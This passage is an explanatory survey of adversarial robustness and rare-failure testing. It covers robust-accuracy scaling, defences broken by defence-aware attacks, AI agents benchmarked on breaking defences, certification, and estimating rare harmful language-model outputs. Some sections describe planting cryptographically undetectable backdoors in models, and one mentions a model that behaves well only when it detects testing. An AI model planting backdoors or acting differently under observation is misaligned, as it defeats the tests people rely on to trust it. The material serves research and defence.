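where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains.

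The formulas suggested that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed this by training a network less than a third of its size on more images with the same computing budget. The smaller network scored about one point higher. With a larger budget, they then reached the record of 73.71%.

They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, regardless of computing power. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Their own best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

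To find out what the last 10% consisted of, three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The team judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into a clear picture of something else. Assuming people would correctly label every image the network got right, average human accuracy on the full test set would be about 90.5%. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

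The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because one comes from extrapolating a fitted curve across nine orders of magnitude and the other from three people's judgements of attacks on a single network. But the invalid images do show a problem with the benchmark, since a change of 8/255 can evidently make the original label wrong for some of these tiny photographs.

The record has lasted more than two years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, and Bunzel found in July that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. The lack of newer entries may partly reflect a change of interest. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that progress on small image changes has been slow and that researchers have moved on to language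 models, where the problems are even harder to define.

### Defences that only blocked the search

Many defences looked much better than adversarial training when first published. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference whose inventors claimed they could resist an attacker who knows the weights. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which hid the bad inputs from the usual attacks but didn't remove them.

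The earlier linear classifier gives each of 10,000 pixels a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, so an attacker can lower its score by 10 by changing every pixel by 0.01. Suppose a defence first rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.01. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent therefore never changes the input, and the classifier appears perfectly robust. But changing each pixel by 0.01 still moves every rounded value by one step and lowers the score by 10. An attacker can find this change immediately by computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

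Rounding produces a shattered gradient, which is missing or wrong because some step of the computation has no useful slope. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two other kinds of obfuscation. Some defences make random choices, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. Others run a network many times in a row, so the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows without limit as it passes back through the runs. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks for all three.

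One sign of obfuscated gradients is that an attack without gradients succeeds where a gradient attack fails, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. An attacker who can use gradients has more information and should never do worse. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against treating a list of five such signs as a test for defences to pass, because some defences with obfuscated gradients don't show them.

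The stronger test is a defence-aware attack, designed for the particular defence. RobustBench lists several networks that people built by adding a component to an existing adversarially trained one. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, and a neural ODE block replaces ordinary layers with a continuous process:

| Addition | Images | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, lowest known |
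|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The lowest figures for MeanSparse come from attacks that replace its gradient with a usable approximation. For the neural ODE block, the attacker also tried images made to fool the original network. All four improvements disappeared. The top ImageNet entry also uses MeanSparse. Its figure of 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may be too high.

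RobustBench explains that defence-aware attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised. It therefore excludes defences that make random choices or run an optimisation loop for each image. Even for standard attacks, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) cautions against relying on ready-made code without checking that it works properly.

### AI agents that break defences

Designing a separate attack for every defence takes expert time, which AI agents might save. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, to measure how well agents do this work. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to produce images that fool the defence.

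To find suitable defences, they searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 different defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 tidy versions of known defences from an online course. The scores published in July 2025 were:

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
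|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The two single models perform almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one breaks more than twice as many of the research defences. An agent's score on clean teaching code is therefore a poor predictor of how well it handles real research code.

The 63% of research defences that survived are not necessarily secure. The agents may have missed an attack, and much stronger models have appeared since. A successful attack in AutoAdvExBench also doesn't refute the original paper, because some implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

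### A certificate from random noise

A certificate proves that no change in the perturbation set alters the model's answer for a given image. In 2019, randomised smoothing was the only certification method that worked on ImageNet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for this method for changes of bounded Euclidean length.

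Start with any classifier f. To label an image x, make many copies, add independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and let f label them all. The smoothed classifier g gives the most common answer:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c)

Suppose f labels noisy copies of x "cat" with probability at least p, and an attacker adds a change δ of length r to x. This shifts the centre of the noise, which changes the probability of "cat". The proof gives the lowest value this probability can take, regardless of f's internal structure.

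Imagine designing the worst possible f. It must answer "cat" on a region that contains a share p of the original noise, but the region should contain as little of the moved noise as possible. The best points to include are those that the move makes much less likely. For normal noise, the ratio of a point's new probability density to its old one depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The worst region therefore consists of everything up to some flat boundary at right angles to δ. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, that boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. The move brings the centre of the noise r closer to it, so the probability of "cat" becomes

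Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This is above one half as long as r is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

and a label with more than half the votes must win. Take σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, R is about 1.16, and no change shorter than that can alter the answer.

Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error gives the same number, because a 1% error rate is a 99% success rate. But their formula estimates the distance to the original classifier f's errors, and it assumes a roughly flat boundary. The guarantee for g holds for a boundary of any shape, because a flat boundary is the worst case in the proof.

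The program has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore describes the guarantee as probabilistic. If we accept a 0.1% chance of error, 688 noisy copies that all get the same label are enough to show that p is at least 0.99. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, R is only about 1.9 when σ = 0.5. A larger σ would increase R, but only while f still classifies the noisier images correctly.

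Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly labelled under every change of length less than 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by cleaning up each noisy copy with an image-generating model before classifying it.

That happens to match the 71.0% that Wang measured with AutoAttack, but the two perturbation sets are very different. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, alters each value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255. The usual ImageNet limit allows every value to change by up to four steps, for a maximum length of about 6.1. However, the certificate covers some changes that the usual limit forbids, such as a large change to a single pixel.

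*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes by using different noise, as well as several negative results about smoothing.

### Bounds and exact verification

Other certificates come from analysing the network itself. Bound propagation starts with the range of values that each pixel may take, then works out a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, the network classifies every input in the perturbation set correctly.

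The ranges are safe but often too wide. Suppose a tiny network has one input x, two units and an output that means "cat" when it is positive:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

score = a − b − 0.35

The image has x = 0.5, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1, so x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b lies between 0 and 0.1. The method combines the lowest a with the highest b and gets a score of −0.05, so it can't certify the image. But no single x gives both values, because a is lowest at x = 0.4 and b is highest at x = 0.6.

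Exact verification avoids this by considering each case separately. If x is at most 0.5, b is zero and the score is x − 0.35, which is at least 0.05. If x is more than 0.5, the score is x − (x − 0.5) − 0.35 = 0.15. The score is positive in both cases, which proves that every allowed change leaves the answer "cat".

The problem is that the number of cases doubles with each unit that may be either on or off, so 50 such units can produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Good solvers combine the two methods. They compute bounds first, split a unit into cases only when the bounds are inconclusive, and stop as soon as they have a proof or an adversarial example. Their running time is still exponential in the worst case, and networks like those at the top of RobustBench are far too large for these solvers.

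A designer can instead train a network so that its bounds stay narrow. RobustBench includes one such network, from 2020, with a certified accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The best adversarially trained network is correct on more than twice as many images, both with and without an attack, but nobody can prove its robust accuracy. RobustBench concentrates on defences without proofs, so this entry is not the best result for certified networks.

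### Whether secret randomness protects a network

A secret seed protects a hash table even if the attacker knows the rest of the code. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) applied a similar idea to neural networks by resizing each image by a random amount and placing it at a random position on a blank background before classifying it. The size and position were chosen afresh for every image, so an attacker who knew the method still could not predict them. In the paper's tests, attacks that took many steps almost always fooled the undefended networks but had very little effect on the defended ones.

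Those attacks used one fixed pattern or a few. Athalye and colleagues defeated the defence by searching for a change that works on average over the random choices r:

max over δ in Δ of E[ L(f_r(x + δ), y) ]

The attacker estimates the gradient by drawing some patterns, computing a gradient for each and averaging the results. The attacker only needs to know how the program draws its patterns, which is in the code.

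The attack works because the same change fools the network under most patterns. Suppose the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels ignores a random half of them each time and doubles the weights of the rest. If the attacker again changes every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction, the score still falls by 5,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 10, whichever pixels remain. Designers of randomised networks and of universal hashing both want good average performance over the seeds on the worst input. Hashing achieves this because two keys that collide under one seed almost certainly don't collide under another, whereas the randomised network's bad inputs are largely the same for every seed.

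Randomness can help if the possible classifiers have different weaknesses. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot and colleagues (2020) start with one classifier and add a second that does best on the images that fool the first. They prove that, for suitable probabilities, choosing between the two at random gives a lower error rate under attack than always using the first. The attacker in this model adapts to the mixture but is penalized for larger changes. Mixing helps because, if no single change fools both classifiers, an attacker who faces a fair coin toss between them succeeds at most half the time. However, an attacker who can submit the same image ten times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

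The theorem compares the mixture only with the first classifier, not with other deterministic classifiers. When there are two labels, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the random one. Suppose a random classifier answers 1 with probability p(x). We can replace it with a fixed rule that answers 1 whenever p(x) is above a threshold t. For an image whose correct label is 1, let m be the lowest value of p that the attacker can reach. The random classifier then errs with probability 1 − m. The fixed rule errs only if t is at least m, which also has probability 1 − m if t is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The same argument works for images labelled 0. Averaged over t, the fixed rules therefore have the same robust error as the random classifier, so at least one of them does no worse. Lucas Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues published a more detailed analysis of this question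 in 2023.

So randomness isn't essential here, at least with two labels, although computing p(x) exactly may take a lot of computation. A hash table can't do without randomness in the same way, because any fixed hash function that maps many possible keys to few slots has a list of colliding keys that an attacker could use.

Randomised smoothing works much like the fixed rule. It estimates how often f gives each answer when noise is added to the image and reports the most frequent one, so its output is deterministic apart from sampling error. The noise helps because averaging over it makes the probabilities change slowly as the image changes. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows f, σ and every weight. Defences that add noise but answer from a single run have no such guarantee. Popovic and colleagues found that much of these defences' apparent robustness often comes from obfuscated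 gradients.

### Declining to answer

All of these guarantees depend on a perturbation set, and real attackers may submit inputs outside it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker choose any test inputs, but also lets the classifier abstain.

Their algorithm receives labelled training examples from a distribution P and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, some or all of which an attacker may have chosen. It guarantees few errors on the test inputs it answers, and it rarely abstains on inputs that come from P. The attacker may know everything about the algorithm and have unlimited computing power.

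Suppose, for example, that the correct label is "yes" inside some unknown interval of numbers and "no" outside it. The training examples include "no" at 2, "yes" at many points from 3 to 7, and "no" at 8. Every interval that fits these examples contains 5, so the classifier answers "yes" there. Some of these intervals contain 2.5 and others don't, so the classifier abstains on 2.5, and an attacker can send that input any number of times without causing an error. With plenty of training data, the fitting intervals disagree on few ordinary inputs.

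The theorem applies to classes of functions with a bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of two, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. The theorem also assumes that the correct rule belongs to the class. Large neural networks can fit almost any labelling of their training images, so a bound of this kind guarantees very little about them.

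Researchers have tried training detectors that reject adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such methods in 2017. An attacker who knows about a detector can include its output in the loss and search for an image that fools both the detector and the classifier. Rejecting an input can also create a problem, because the system may still have to act. A spam filter can pass a doubtful message to a person, but a self-driving car that declines to classify a sign still has to decide whether to stop.

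## Rare failures that average-case testing misses

Most neural networks in use have no certificates, so developers rely on testing them with sample inputs. This works well for finding common failures, but it can easily miss rare ones.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails on one input in a million, and a developer tests it on 100,000 random inputs. The chance that the developer sees no failure at all is

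(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

If people then use the model ten million times a day, it fails about ten times a day.

A clean record does limit how high the failure rate can be. If the true rate is p, the model passes N independent tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so after N tests without a failure,

p ≤ 3/N, with 95% confidence

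If a model passes N independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/N. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least one of the N tests more than 95% of the time. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 3 in 100,000, which still allows 300 failures a day if the model is used ten million times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. A single failure among the N tests raises the limit to about 4.7/N.

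The limit holds only for the distribution that the developer sampled. Suppose the model fails on every request in some unusual file format, and one test input in a million has that format. If a new customer raises the format's share of requests to one in a thousand, the model fails 10,000 times a day, even though the model itself hasn't changed. An attacker can send only requests in that format. The limit also requires fresh test inputs, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model to the same test set can overfit to it.

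### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by inducing serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Most famously, they let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger KataGo tended to detect too late. The attacking programs could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

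The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

Ordinary matches would not have revealed the weakness. If KataGo had won 3,000 games in a row against professionals, the formula above would put its chance of losing to such players at no more than 0.1%, but professionals don't normally play like the attacking programs. KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself. A copy of KataGo is a strong opponent, but it has the same weakness, so it is unlikely to steer the game towards positions that expose it.

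Repairs have had limited success. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained in versions of KataGo adversarially trained against the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Go should be an easy case for a defender, because the rules are fixed, a failure is a lost game, and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs.

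### Making rare failures common

If a failure is much rarer than one in N, N random tests will almost certainly miss it, whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways of estimating such probabilities.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, in which failures are common, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x, then

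P(failure) = E[ p(x)/q(x) · (1 if the model fails on x, else 0) ], with x drawn from q

Suppose an input has three tokens, each of which is independently an exclamation mark 1% of the time, and the model fails only when all three are. The failure probability is one in a million. If we instead sample from a distribution q that makes each token an exclamation mark half the time, one sample in eight is a failure. Each failure is weighted by (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million, so the average over all samples is still expected to be one in a million. About 800 samples from q give an estimate to within roughly 10%, while ordinary sampling would need about 100 million for the same accuracy.

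Choosing a good q requires some knowledge of which inputs cause the failure. Wu and Hilton used gradients to get it, in two methods. The simpler one adjusts the probability of each token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Both methods require the original probabilities of the inputs, and both have to find some inputs on which the model fails.

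Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary samples, records the values inside the network and estimates how often they would reach the region where the model fails, even if no sample causes a failure. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each sample's internal values into two parts, a and b, and combines every a with every b, so 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion combinations. The extra combinations help most when both parts contribute equally to the failure, and they add no information if only a matters. The method assumes that a and b are independent, but the program only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

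Wu and Hilton tested the methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The "failure" was that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular one, with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples and gave each method a budget of roughly 65,536 runs. Averaged over eight kinds of input, their results correspond to these typical errors, where 5 means that an estimate is five times too high or too low:

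| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Activation extrapolation, normal curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best, but these figures overstate how well every method would work in practice. Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would know in a real application. The inputs were also artificial, with each token drawn independently. A harmful action by a real system usually involves far more than one token.

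*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failures and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining parts gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

Their own method reaches a rare event in stages. If one sample in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six thresholds, the probability is one in a million, but no stage involves anything rarer than one in ten. The method moves the network's internal values towards the failure instead of searching for text, so it relies on a fitted distribution of those values. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for best on the two-layer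 one. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the method that recombines parts did best because its estimates were too high. Someone checking a model for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that looks safe may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each test query and use the highest values to predict the chance for the worst query in a much larger set.

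Let Q(n) be the level of risk that one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ

and fits C and k to the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose one query in 100 has a risk above e⁻¹⁶ (about one in nine million), and one in 1,000 has a risk above e⁻⁸ (one in 3,000). The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in n, so one query in 10,000 should have a risk above e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and one in 100,000 a risk above e⁻², or 14%. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore give warning of a serious failure even if every answer it produced was harmless.

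Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on two Claude models and their base models, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful text. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the sampled queries instead of the ten riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

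The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Because the forecast is fitted to only ten points, an unlucky test set can make it inaccurate. Measuring small risks by asking the same question repeatedly also takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk and uses the results in similar forecasts.

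### Estimates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of a rare failure from a network's structure, without finding an example of the failure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, and we can tell from the network's structure that they are independent. If each condition holds one time in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

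In May 2026 the group achieved part of this goal for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the approximate distribution of the values inside the network. It never runs the network on an input.

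A program can easily calculate a single unit's average output from the distribution of its input, without sampling. If the input z follows the standard normal distribution and the unit outputs max(0, z), its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples typically gives an error of about 0.006. The distribution also gives the probability that z exceeds 5, about 3 in ten million, which 10,000 samples would almost certainly miss. In a deeper network, the values are correlated and no longer exactly normal, so the program also tracks a limited set of corrections, called cumulants. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

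Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the program needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks whose units compute polynomials, but the experiments used units that compute max(0, z). In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the program were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times more efficient. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

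The program's advantage over sampling was clearest for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with that budget would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

Trained networks are much harder. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the program leaves out some corrections that training can make important. The group also has a collection of tiny trained networks, and its *AlgZoo* says that matching sampling on one with just 432 parameters would be a major research breakthrough.

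Depth is a problem even with random weights. In the first phase of a 2026 contest, entrants had to estimate the average output of random networks with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and halved their depth to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

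If such estimates ever work for large trained networks, developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a disaster that has never occurred in training. Adversarial training can target only the failures that its attacks find.

### Backdoors that no test can detect

A company that trains a model for a customer could deliberately hide a failure in it by planting a backdoor. The model would then behave normally until someone who knows a secret makes a small change to the input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient program can detect by testing the model's answers.

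Random testing has no realistic chance of finding such a trigger. If activating it requires guessing a 128-bit secret, running a billion tests a second for the age of the universe would succeed with a probability of about one in a trillion. Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would be essentially zero, but the person with the secret could cause a failure every time.

A stronger result has been proved only for some training methods that use random features, where a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Together, the two results rule out a general test that could prove a model from an untrusted supplier to be safe, but neither shows that honestly trained models contain backdoors.

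In 2025 Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a customer can remove a backdoor without detecting it, for certain kinds of task. Suppose the customer knows that the correct answer f(x) is x times a fixed number, but doesn't know the number. To find f(7), the customer picks a random number r, asks the model for f(7 + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. If 7 is the trigger, the model almost certainly never receives it. Recognising photographs has no known structure of this kind.

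### When a rare failure is acceptable

No developer can test every input, so the practical disagreement is about which systems need a guarantee that covers all of them. Wu and Hilton give several reasons to care about failures too rare to appear in training. A model may handle far more inputs in use than it did in training, and some failures would be unacceptable even once. Attackers or new circumstances can make a rare input common. A model might also behave well only when it detects signs of testing, in which case passing its tests would be no evidence of how it behaves in use.

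When a failure would cause irreversible harm, the failure rate must be extremely low. A system used ten million times a day is used about 36.5 billion times in ten years. To keep the chance of even one catastrophe in that time below 1%, the failure rate has to be below about 3 in ten trillion. Demonstrating this by sampling would take about 11 trillion tests without a failure, or 3,000 years at ten million tests a day.

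A guarantee against rare failures may be impossible to get. Existing certificates mostly cover small changes to an image, and nobody has a precise description of every harmful answer a language model could give. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can also find failures too rare ever to come up in practice. Guarding against unlikely failures can make ordinary performance worse. For example, an app that labels holiday photographs might make ten bizarre mistakes a day in ten million uses, which its users can correct. A defence that prevented these mistakes but lowered ordinary accuracy by one percentage point would add 100,000 mistakes a day.

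This argument is convincing for the photo app, but it depends on the failures being independent and easy to reverse. Suppose three models check each other's work, and each fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a billion inputs. But if one input in 10,000 fools all three, they fail together about 100,000 times as often. Adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks, so independence is a poor assumption whenever someone might be choosing the inputs. Even without an attacker, copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and those copies serve millions of people.

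When a model's failures could do serious harm and its behavior can't be guaranteed, developers can often use a simpler program outside the model to guarantee a limit on the harm. An assistant that pays bills might have to send every payment through a program that refuses to transfer more than $500 a day from any account without a person's approval. Like introsort's limit on depth, this protection doesn't depend on which inputs arrive. It can't help if the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon. The operator would also need a cap on total payments, because an attack that worked on a million accounts could still take $500 million in a day.
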